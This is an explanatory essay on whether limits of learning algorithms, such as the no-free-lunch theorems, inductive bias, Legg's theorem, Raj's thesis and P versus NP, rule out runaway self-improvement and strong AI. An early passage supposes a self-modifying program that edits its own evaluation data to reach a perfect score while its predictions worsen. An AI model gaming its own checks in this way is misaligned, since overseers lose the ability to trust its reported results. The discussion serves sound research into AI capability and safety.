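# Do the limits of learning algorithms and AI architectures rule out runaway self-improvement and strong AI?

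## The argument and the claim it is meant to refute

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a more capable version of itself or a successor, which then does the same. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether this process would accelerate and carry machines far beyond human ability, or whether the way machines learn sets a limit that self-improvement cannot lift. For decades the process was mostly theoretical. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) observes that parts of it had become ordinary engineering by 2026, with language models revising their own answers, training on text they have generated and rewriting the software around them.

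### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess about the AI of the 2020s, but he declined to guess what principles later machines would devise.

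Even if every machine can design a better one, the argument does not establish how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to build. Much of the later debate is about this gap. For example, suppose the first machine has an ability of 1, the second improves on it by 0.5, and each later improvement is half the size of the previous one. The machines' abilities would then be 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, never reaching 2 even though every machine designs a better one.

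An explosion also needs an assumption about growth. Runaway growth is recursive self-improvement in which each round of gains comes faster than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that "faster" can mean two things. Under exponential growth, the amount gained each year rises while the percentage gained stays the same. This can be quite slow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Most writers on the explosion assume something faster, usually hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Thorstad illustrates this with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite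 at 18.

Runaway self-improvement also requires this kind of growth to last. The world's population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

### How a machine learns

The case against Good's conclusion starts from how learning systems work. Suppose a program has to predict the postage for a parcel from its weight. Its makers decide beforehand that it will multiply the weight by one number and add another. They then give it three past parcels, which cost €2 for 1 kg, €4 for 2 kg and €6 for 3 kg. A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that finds the two numbers from these examples, for instance by starting with random values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error in the predictions. *Training* means running that procedure.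 In this example, training produces the rule "multiply by 2 and add 0", so the program predicts €8 for a 4 kg parcel.

The *architecture* of a learning system is its fixed design, which determines what it can compute and how it learns. In the postage program, the architecture is the multiply-and-add formula and the learning algorithm. The two numbers that training finds are what the program has learned, and are not part of the architecture.

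The three examples are also consistent with answers other than €8. The rule 2w + (w − 1)(w − 2)(w − 3), where w is the weight in kilograms, gives the right price for all three parcels, because the product is zero at 1, 2 and 3 kg. For 4 kg it gives €14. Infinitely many other rules also fit the examples. The program arrives at €8 only because its makers built in the assumption that postage rises in a straight line with weight. A learner's *inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that lead it to some generalisations rather than others that fit the same data.

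The assumption that lets the program learn from three parcels also limits it. If another carrier charged the square of the weight, the same parcels would cost €1, €4 and €9. The straight line that best fits those prices predicts about €37 for a 10 kg parcel, but the true price is €100. More examples could change which line fits best, but the program would still be limited to a straight line.

Now suppose the program can modify itself. It might add a term for the square of the weight and keep the change if its predictions improve. To check whether they have, it needs an *evaluator*, such as a list of parcels with known prices that were not used in training. In other systems the evaluator may be a proof checker, a software test suite, a learned judge or a person. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator bounded self-refinement. They contrast it with open-ended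 self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. A postage program that could edit its own list of known prices would be open-ended, and it might reach a perfect score while its predictions got worse.

Large language models differ from this program mainly in being larger and more complex in design. Their architecture is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts billions of numbers in that network, compared with two in the postage program.

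### Two meanings of "strong AI"

Strong AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The phrase also has an older sense, from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where it means the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things. Searle contrasted this with weak AI, the view that the computer is just a powerful tool for studying the mind.

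Searle attacked the strong thesis with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following English instructions for matching one set of symbols with another. In time his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker, yet he understands none of them. Because the example requires performance this good, Searle's argument is compatible with machines that do everything people can do, and it has no bearing on how far a self-improving system could go. It differs in this respect from the argument from the limits of learning, which is only about what machines are able to do.

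### The opposing argument in five premises

Opponents of the explosion move from cases like the straight line to a claim about all learning machines. Laid out in steps, their argument has five premises:

1. Every usable learner has built-in assumptions that limit what it can learn efficiently.
2. So there is a task complexity beyond which it fails.
3. A system improving itself cannot lift that limit from within.
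4. What it gains from outside comes too slowly for runaway growth.
5. The limit lies below strong AI.

The words "usable" and "efficiently" matter in premise 1 because a learner with hardly any assumptions might eventually find every pattern, but it could need more examples or computing power than anyone will ever have.

Premise 2 adds a scale of complexity. The postage program fails on squares, which are not complicated, so a list of things a learner cannot do does not by itself establish a threshold of complexity. A threshold requires a measure of task complexity, and writers use several: the length of the shortest description of a solution, the number of computing steps it takes, or the time a skilled person needs. These measures can rank the same task differently, so a limit on one may not show up on another. A very short program will print a trillion digits of pi, but it has to run through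 an enormous number of steps. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a computer almost no time.

Premise 3 looks odd at first because the postage program seemed to escape its limit by adding a squared term. Defenders reply that the programmer's rule for adding terms already allowed squares, so the limit always applied to the whole system, including the part that modifies it. On this view, self-modification lets a system explore what its design allows but never go beyond it.

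Premise 4 concerns all outside inputs, such as new data, faster chips, experimental results and human researchers' ideas. Under this premise, these inputs can raise the limit but arrive too slowly to sustain an explosion. Only Premise 5 compares machines with people.

Premises 1 to 4 yield the conclusion "no runaway growth", but they exclude only runaway growth that continues past the limit. If a system starts far below its limit, its growth could still speed up for a while. Premises 1 to 3 with premise 5 yield "no strong AI", meaning that a system cannot become strong AI by improving itself. The broader conclusion that people will never build strong AI requires premise 5 to cover every architecture people might design and all the outside help they might give it.

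### Unbounded, fast and above human

The two conclusions are independent. Whether a growth curve has a ceiling, whether it speeds up, and whether it passes the human level are three separate questions.

Growth can be unbounded and still slow. In his 2015 review of self-improving software, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Roman Yampolskiy mentions the possibility that a system gets only logarithmic returns when it reinvests its intelligence in itself. If ability equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of rounds of improvement, for example, it reaches about 10 after a thousand rounds, 20 after a million and 30 after a billion. Ability would eventually pass any given level, including the human level, but each round would add less than the one before, so strong AI could arrive without an intelligence explosion.

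Runaway self-improvement can also reach a limit. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), restates Good's argument and suggests that speed and intelligence might rise to the limits of what is physically possible and stop there. Since human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, he thinks the process could still take machines far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time. But self-improvement could also stop at a lower level, at least for some abilities. There could be runaway growth for a time without strong AI if, for example, a system improved rapidly at writing software but stopped improving while it was still worse than people at choosing which problems to work on.

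Running faster can also be confused with being able to learn more. In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) imagined a human-level AI that never improves its own software. Extrapolating from the falling cost of computing, he reckoned that ten years later the same program would run a thousand times as fast on hardware of the same price. It could read a book in a second and complete a college course in ten minutes. Most people would call such a machine more powerful than a human, and Hall granted that this conclusion is hard to resist, but the range of things it could ultimately learn would not change. He also noted that if people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can presumably build another at the same level. It does not follow that either AI can improve without limit.

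Some AI developers treat these claims separately in their planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists five assumptions behind the company's safety work. One is that AI will not stop advancing once it equals the most capable humans. Another is that automated research could set off accelerating growth through a feedback loop. The paper gives separate evidence for each.

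### Who defends which premise

Sceptics hold different views, and many would reject part of the five-premise argument. The AI researcher François Chollet defends premise 1. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Chollet's claim that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, because no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that AI only has to work in our world, where the future is related to the past. Hall set out the argument from inductive bias in order to reject it.

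Toby Walsh relied more on the history of AI research. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) he wrote that learning algorithms frequently stop improving at a task and that no amount of tweaking then helps, which is close to premise 2. He added that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had got much better at recognising speech and objects without getting any better at improving deep learning. People had made those improvements. This supports premise 3 as a description of AI in 2016, though historical evidence, unlike a theorem, can go out of date.

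Hector Zenil defends premise 3 more formally in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), arguing that language models trained on their own output will not enter runaway self-improvement by themselves. He restricts the result to the training loops he specifies and leaves open what a system that combined neural networks with explicit symbolic models could do, so he is not committed to premise 5. The writer Eryk Salvaggio makes a similar point in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), comparing a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker and produces noise.

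The usual evidence on premise 4 is about resources and research. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall used skill at prediction as a stand-in for intelligence and argued that a system can improve this skill only a little through better algorithms, so growth depends on data and hardware. Thorstad's position also belongs under premise 4, because he doubts the growth assumptions but is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He distinguishes his position from that of writers such as Hubert Dreyfus, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who deny that machines will reach the human level any time soon. Their conclusion is closer to premise 5 and does not require a view about growth rates.

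Premise 5 also has a mathematical version, a claimed proof from 2024 that no feasible amount of computing could produce human-level AI by learning from data. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) replies chiefly that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed. It also argues that any proof of this kind would probably have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions built into real learning algorithms, although the 2024 proof does not directly involve it. An algorithm whose assumptions happened to suit the task might succeed where a blind search would be hopeless. On that view, the assumptions that count as a restriction in premise 1 could be what makes strong AI feasible.

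## Why every learner needs built-in assumptions

Premise 1 is that every usable learner has built-in assumptions that limit what it can learn efficiently. Its best-known support is the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s. The theorems establish something narrower than the impossibility of a general-purpose learner, which writers often cite them as proving. How much this narrower result matters depends on the kind of world the learner is in.

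### The no-free-lunch theorems

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the theorems with an example about bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight. Suppose a learner is told that six kinds are not tasty and has to predict the labels of the other two. Four of the 256 labellings still fit the data. The table compares a learner that expects the pattern to continue with one that expects it to reverse.

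| Truth about the two unseen bowls | Mistakes if the learner predicts "not tasty" twice | Mistakes if the learner predicts "tasty" twice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both learners make one mistake on average, no better than tossing a coin. A learner that predicted one tasty bowl and one bland one would get the same average. The average is also the same whatever the labels on the first six bowls, so averaged over all 256 labellings, every possible learner is wrong about exactly half of the unseen bowls.

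David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the general version. Suppose there are a finite number of possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and a learner sees the labels of only some of them. If every way of assigning the labels is equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on the inputs it hasn't seen. The theorem leaves out the training inputs because a learner can memorise their labels.

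A companion theorem by Wolpert and William Macready covers search, where an algorithm looks for the input with the best score. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to inputs, all search algorithms do equally well, as long as none of them tests the same input twice. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for equal performance. The problems must all be equally likely, and the set must include every problem you could make by shuffling the scores of any problem in it among the inputs. Problems that people want to solve are unlikely to form such a set. Shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps, for instance, would produce noise, and people don't need to find the highest point in noise.

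Under the theorems, even a system that tests its own changes needs built-in assumptions. The self-modifying postage program kept a change if it improved predictions for parcels outside the training data, a method called cross-validation. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps whichever candidate does worst on the held-back data. Over all possible worlds, anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation does. No scientist would use it, but the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has ever stated mathematically. Adding an evaluator therefore adds another assumption to the system, though a very plausible one.

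### Why the average may not matter in our world

The two learners in the table tie only because all four possible truths have the same weight. This seemingly neutral weighting amounts to assuming that the past has nothing to do with the future. Yudkowsky points out in his reply for MIRI that someone who starts from this assumption and sees a coin land heads a thousand times will still give tails an even chance on the next toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise argue that a uniform average builds in the assumption that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that no learner then beats chance.

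Wolpert uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a description of our world. He argues that you can't defend an algorithm just by pointing out that the real world is more orderly, because for every kind of order that suits the algorithm there is another that makes it fail. You would have to show that the regularities in our world are the ones your algorithm assumes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because it was Wolpert who claimed that all algorithms are equivalent, and that claim depends on a weighting he has not justified.

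They also show that part of the result holds without any weighting. Every algorithm that goes straight from data to predictions does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. In a textbook version, if the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is always a task on which its expected error is above one quarter, even though some other learner makes no errors. This is the part of premise 1 that has a proof, but the proof guarantees only that each learner fails on some task, and those tasks could all be ones that never come up.

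Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a dataset picked at random from all possible datasets would almost certainly contain no pattern for a learner to find. They measure a dataset's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. A string of a million zeros has a very low Kolmogorov complexity because a line of code will print it, but such strings are rare. At most about one string in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself.

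Real datasets do contain patterns. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of ordinary image and tabular datasets, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, into images and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks generalised well even though the tables have no spatial structure. Even language models with random, untrained parameters were more likely to continue number sequences in simple ways. The researchers conclude that one flexible learner with a bias towards simplicity can handle many different fields, because that bias suits all of them. However, these were datasets that people had already found worth collecting, so the evidence is stronger for familiar problems than for those a self-improving system might face later.

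Assumptions also differ in how much they restrict a learner. In his reply, Yudkowsky compares several rules for predicting a coin. One always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is ideal if the coin has that bias and poor otherwise. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. If the true figure is 73 percent, Laplace's rule will be close to it after a couple of hundred tosses, and it would learn a 7 percent coin just as well. But if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the rule will keep predicting about one half forever, while a person would soon see the pattern. Each step up in generality requires some extra data, but the amount can be small.

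The argument resurfaced in December 2025, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but maintained that a general architecture can, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

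LeCun and three co-authors replied a few months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people and machines never have enough time or memory to handle more than a small fraction of all possible problems, and that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has next to nothing for each. This is probably the fullest recent defence of premise 1, but it does not support premise 5. They propose that the field aim for AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do.

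### Hall's argument from inductive bias

The no-free-lunch theorems are about accuracy, whereas premise 1 is about learning efficiently. Hall's 2007 argument connects the two. Any learning system must have an inductive bias, and the faster and more effectively it learns, the stronger that bias has to be. A stronger bias makes the system less general and more likely to settle in a local maximum, like a climber in fog who only walks uphill and stops on the first small hill. Systems with weak biases avoid this, but they fail on all but small problems. So any usable learner has limited generality, and a universal one is impossible.

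Hall replied that a mind has many modules, each with its own bias, and that the mind's general learning ability has a bias that comes from experience and is not fixed. A community of learners can then search through possible biases until one fits. Goldblum and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. An algorithm that tries many kinds of learner and picks the best by cross-validation loses little by having so many to choose from, and its gains in accuracy soon outweigh that loss.

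A defender of premise 1 can answer, as with the postage program that added a squared term, that the limit still covers the whole collection. That is correct, and the weaker no-free-lunch theorem applies to the collection. But the argument then shows only that some bias remains, and a large and varied collection could have a bias broad enough for nearly everything people care about.

### Solomonoff induction

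In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described what may be the most general learner possible. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a sequence by a weighted vote among all the programs that could have produced the symbols so far. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. After HTHTHTHT, the short program "keep alternating" easily outweighs the longer programs that alternate for eight symbols and then do something else.

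This method will eventually learn any pattern that a program can generate. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* cites Solomonoff's proof that the expected distance between the method's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over an endless sequence, is finite. The predictions must therefore approach the true probabilities.

Even Solomonoff induction has an inductive bias, though a very mild one. It gives shorter programs more weight, which is an assumption about the world like any other. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses the method's apparent contradiction of the no-free-lunch theorems, but Wolpert sees no conflict.

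No computer can run this method, because it would have to know which programs will go on to produce another symbol and which will run forever without producing one. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can settle such questions in general. Hall still found the method encouraging, because there seems to be no barrier to better and better approximations of it. He thought this ruled out any theorem showing that learning machines must stop improving at a fixed level.

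### Legg's theorem

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, works out what better approximations require. It considers computable predictors, which are programs that read the start of a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It may use any amount of time, memory and data.

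The proof begins with any predictor and constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what that predictor would predict, so it gets every digit wrong. If the predictor always answers 0, for example, the sequence is 1111..., which a better predictor would learn at once. A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is at most slightly higher than the predictor's.

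Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. The sequence that defeats it must then have a complexity of more than n bits. The predictor is at least about as complex as that sequence, so its own complexity must also be at least about n bits. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. The shortest program that can learn every sequence of up to a billion bits of complexity is therefore about a billion bits long.

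This result is the closest thing to a proof that a learner's built-in content limits the complexity of what it can learn, and it holds even with unlimited computing power. But it is about learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor can learn individual sequences far more complex than itself. For instance, a predictor that always answers 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a trillion random digits and continues with zeros forever.

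Another of Legg's results weakens the cap much more. One short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, however long the sequence's description is. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, and it is hard to see how anything in nature or human affairs would produce one. But the short predictor is hopelessly slow, because it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. For sequences that the world might contain, the obstacle is computing time rather than the amount of built-in information.

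Legg also proves that, beyond some level of complexity, no one can prove from a given system of mathematical axioms that any particular program is a predictor of that power. He estimates that this level is only around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. Very general learners may exist, but people or machines looking for them would have to rely on experiments.

### Raj's thesis

Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, estimates how long it would take a learner to get past its limits, which neither Hall nor Legg did. In the paper, an agent is a program that controls a body with sensors and limbs. A goal is a pair of states, one to start from and one to reach, and a goalset is any collection of goals. Raj ignores the memory and computing steps the agent uses and counts only what it uses up in its environment, such as energy and elapsed time.

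An agent's *start size* is the number of bits in its program and data before it learns anything. The *description complexity* of a goalset is the start size of the smallest agent that can effectively achieve every goal in it. Raj's first principle is that any goalset can be extended with goals that raise its description complexity. In an environment of unlimited complexity, no finite agent could start out able to do everything.

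A small agent might still learn what it lacks, so Raj adds a principle about learning. To learn a goalset efficiently, an agent must already have certain building blocks for representing its environment, which Raj calls *microconcepts*. A plausible example is the idea that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. "Efficiently" means that the median cost of learning over repeated trials stays within a set target. An agent that lacks some of the microconcepts can get them only by evolutionary change, by which Raj means changes that must be tried out because nobody can calculate their benefit beforehand. On Raj's third principle, agents therefore need a larger start size to learn larger goalsets efficiently whenever the extra goals require new microconcepts.

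Raj then estimates the cost of evolving an agent that starts with no knowledge. Let C be the number of bits it needs before it can learn the goalset efficiently. Raj assumes that there is always a better agent within R bits of the current one. Since R bits have 2ᴿ possible settings, each round tests 2ᴿ variants and keeps the best, and after C/R rounds the agent has all C bits. The cost of testing a variant is proportional to the number of bits it has accumulated, at a rate of κ per bit. The last tests cost κC each, and the average test costs half that. Multiplying the variants per round, the number of rounds and the average cost of a test gives

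2ᴿ × C/R × ½κC = ½ · 2ᴿ · κ · C²/R.

For a human-like learner, Raj sets C at 400 million bits, because estimates of the useful information in the human genome run from 200 to 800 million. An agent of this size would take 25 years to learn what an average person learns in that time, so κ is 25 years divided by 400 million bits, or about 0.00000006 years per bit. R is 30, which means about a billion variants per round, and Raj supposes that the environment can hold a billion agents at once. The search takes 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years of agents' time in total, or about 170 million years with a billion agents running at once. Counting rounds gives the same result, since 400 million bits in steps of 30 is about 13.3 million rounds, at an average of 12.5 years each.

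Raj concludes that we should discount the possibility that AI will cross some threshold and then recursively create ever more powerful AI in a very short time. This conclusion combines premises 1 and 4, since the only way past the limit is far too slow for such an explosion.

### What the 170 million years depend on

Raj acknowledges that the principles behind this estimate are hypotheses, and ends by asking whether they might follow from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Legg's similar-looking theorem does not prove them, because the sequences that require a complex predictor in Legg's setting are practically impossible to compute, and Raj needs a claim about environments like the Earth.

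The numbers are also rather arbitrary. Raj picks R = 30 to make the number of variants match the number of agents, and does not derive it from anything about brains or programs. The formula is extremely sensitive to R. With R = 40 and the same billion agents, the answer becomes about 137 billion years, roughly ten times the age of the universe.

The most important assumption for AI is that the agent starts with nothing. If it instead started with 99 percent of the bits it needs, it would lack only 4 million, which would take about 133,000 rounds at 30 bits a round. Each round would take close to the full 25 years, because testing an almost complete agent means putting it through almost the whole course of learning. The total would be about 3.3 million years, or about 3.3 years if each trial ran a million times faster.

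Raj's formula therefore does not rule out rapid growth in a system that starts close to its target. But the figure of 3.3 years is not a forecast, because it assumes a billion agents running at once, each a million times faster than a person, which would take an absurd amount of computing. It also assumes an environment that responds as fast as the agents act. The board game Go meets this condition because a program can play itself at any speed, and Yudkowsky notes in his reply that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from scratch to far above human level in three days. For a task that involves growing crops or testing drugs, someone would need to build an accurate simulation, which takes much of the knowledge the agent is assumed to lack.

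The agent needs so many trials mostly because it guesses blindly. If it could narrow the billion variants in each round to the thousand most promising, it would need about a millionth as many. Researchers have built systems that guess in roughly this way. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a language model to propose the mutations in an evolutionary search. The model had been trained on computer code, including records of edits, so it could suggest changes like those a programmer might make. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs that each describe a walking robot for a simulated world, although the model's original training had not included this kind of task. *From Text to Life* (2024), a review of work on language models and artificial life, says that earlier artificial evolution was slow partly because mutations were random,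 and finds that model-guided mutation explores robot designs much more quickly.

Learning from recorded human knowledge is even further from blind search. Raj defines the thesis to cover only "unassisted learning", in which no outside agent gives the learner any information about its environment. A language model trained on a large part of everything people have written gets a great deal of such information from them, so the thesis does not cover it.

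A supporter of Raj could reply that people were able to write those texts because evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years finding the microconcepts in human brains, and that a machine that copies the results has not found a way to produce them with less work. This seems right, but it does not help the argument against rapid growth, because evolution has already done the work and copying the results is fast.

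Language models also have enough room for 400 million bits. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that they can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), so a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. That is 35 times Raj's figure and, by the paper's estimate, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-type models. At that rate, 400 million bits would fit into about 111 million parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives an overall range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

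These figures are for stored facts and random strings, however, and a memorised fact is not a microconcept. A model could memorise all of Wikipedia and still lack an idea it needs to learn a new skill efficiently. If people have already recorded that idea, the model may learn it in training. If nobody has thought of it yet, the model would have to find it by experiment, and its progress would depend on how good its guesses are and how long each test takes.

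## Whether hard problems put a wall in front of learning

Premise 2 is that every learner fails beyond some level of task complexity. If complexity means the number of computing steps a task takes, the question belongs to computational complexity theory, which mathematicians have studied for decades. Raj wondered whether the limits on learning agents might follow from P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of that field. Others have argued more directly that the conjecture rules out runaway self-improvement, or that a related theorem rules out creating human-like AI by machine learning.

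### P, NP and the worst case

A salesman wants to visit a number of cities and return home by the shortest route. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible round trips, and a computer that checks a billion trips a second can check them all in a fifth of a millisecond. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips, and the same computer would take almost two years. A method known since 1962 avoids checking every trip and takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. At a billion steps a second, it solves the problem for 20 cities in less than half a second, but 60 cities would take about 130,000 years.

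Because of the 2ⁿ, each extra city roughly doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster could handle fewer than 20 cities beyond those 60. Even if computing speed grew exponentially, the number of cities would grow only linearly.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, "Is there a round trip through all these cities shorter than 5,000 km?" is in NP because an algorithm can quickly add up the distances of a proposed trip. This problem is also NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Problems at least this hard, whether or not they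 are in NP, are called NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, so that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

The conjecture is about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the shortest trip for *every* set of cities, but many sets are still easy. If all the cities lie on the shore of a round lake, for instance, the shortest trip follows the shore, however many cities there are. Even if P ≠ NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could work on every map people care about and fail on strange ones.

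### McDermott's argument against Chalmers

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion has three steps. People build human-level AI, that leads to AI somewhat beyond the human level, and that leads to AI far beyond it. For the second step he relies on "extendible methods", ways of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent AI. In a 2012 response, the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that if P ≠ NP, extendible methods do not exist.

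Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answered this in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true but thought McDermott had defined extendible methods too strictly. His definition requires each round of improvement to produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every problem of a given size from an NP-complete class, and that size must grow each round. An intelligence explosion requires only that programs come to vastly outperform people, who can't solve every instance of these problems either. For example, a dispatcher planning a route through 60 awkwardly placed cities settles for a decent one, and a machine can outperform the dispatcher by finding a better route, even if it isn't the best possible.

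Chalmers also replied to McDermott in 2012, but did not discuss P and NP. He said that his argument needs only a small, finite extension of a method to get from human-level AI to something slightly better, not a method that can be extended forever. He expects the more intelligent systems to come up with new methods after that. The third step of his argument rests on a different assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis: when a designer's intelligence rises by some amount, the intelligence of the systems it can design rises proportionally.

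Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument that AI far beyond the human level is possible, and he thinks his case may depend largely on this claim. Complexity theory can't settle the question, because it has no measure of intelligence. He adds that even if evolution had already brought us close to the best possible algorithms, greater speed and numbers might still take AI much of the way to that level. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists achieved in five years. Even that being couldn't solve the traveling salesman problem for every set of a few hundred cities.

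### Walsh's argument and Gwern's reply

Walsh makes a broader complexity argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*: "Even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity." The arithmetic of the traveling salesman problem supports this. He also points out that some problems, such as determining whether any given program will ever stop, are undecidable and remain so however much performance improves.

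Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that AI researchers mostly use heuristics (rules of thumb that usually give good answers) on problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he thinks heuristics have limits too, and that some classes of problems will be too hard even for a superhuman intelligence that accepts approximate answers. In the salesman's problem, for example, if the cost of travelling between two cities can be any number, no polynomial algorithm can guarantee a trip within a fixed multiple of the cheapest, unless P = NP. With ordinary straight-line distances, however, polynomial algorithms can get as close to the shortest trip as you like. So how severe the limit is depends on more than whether a problem is NP-hard. Despite these limits, Walsh expected in 2016 that superhuman AI would arrive within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that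 its intelligence would grow exponentially.

The technology writer Ramez Naam applies the same kind of reasoning to the design of minds. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70 percent of the AI's own intelligence. In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen objects that the AI could copy itself and get an equally intelligent successor with very little effort. Naam's projections also hold computing power fixed. If the system can acquire more, it may keep improving even though each improvement takes more computation than the one before.

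Gwern reconstructs the general complexity argument and considers every step questionable or false. The argument is that most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small instances of them. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, get only slightly greater rewards, and have little effect in the long run.

The first link fails wherever average or approximate performance is good enough. Researchers have found the exact shortest tour of one set of 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one. People can also change a problem to suit a machine. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can still find its way if someone puts barcodes on the floor.

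Gwern also mentions that a widely believed hardness conjecture, such as P ≠ NP, could turn out to be false. That might make little practical difference, because a polynomial algorithm can still be far too slow. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, running at a billion steps a second, would need about 40 trillion years for a problem of size 2.

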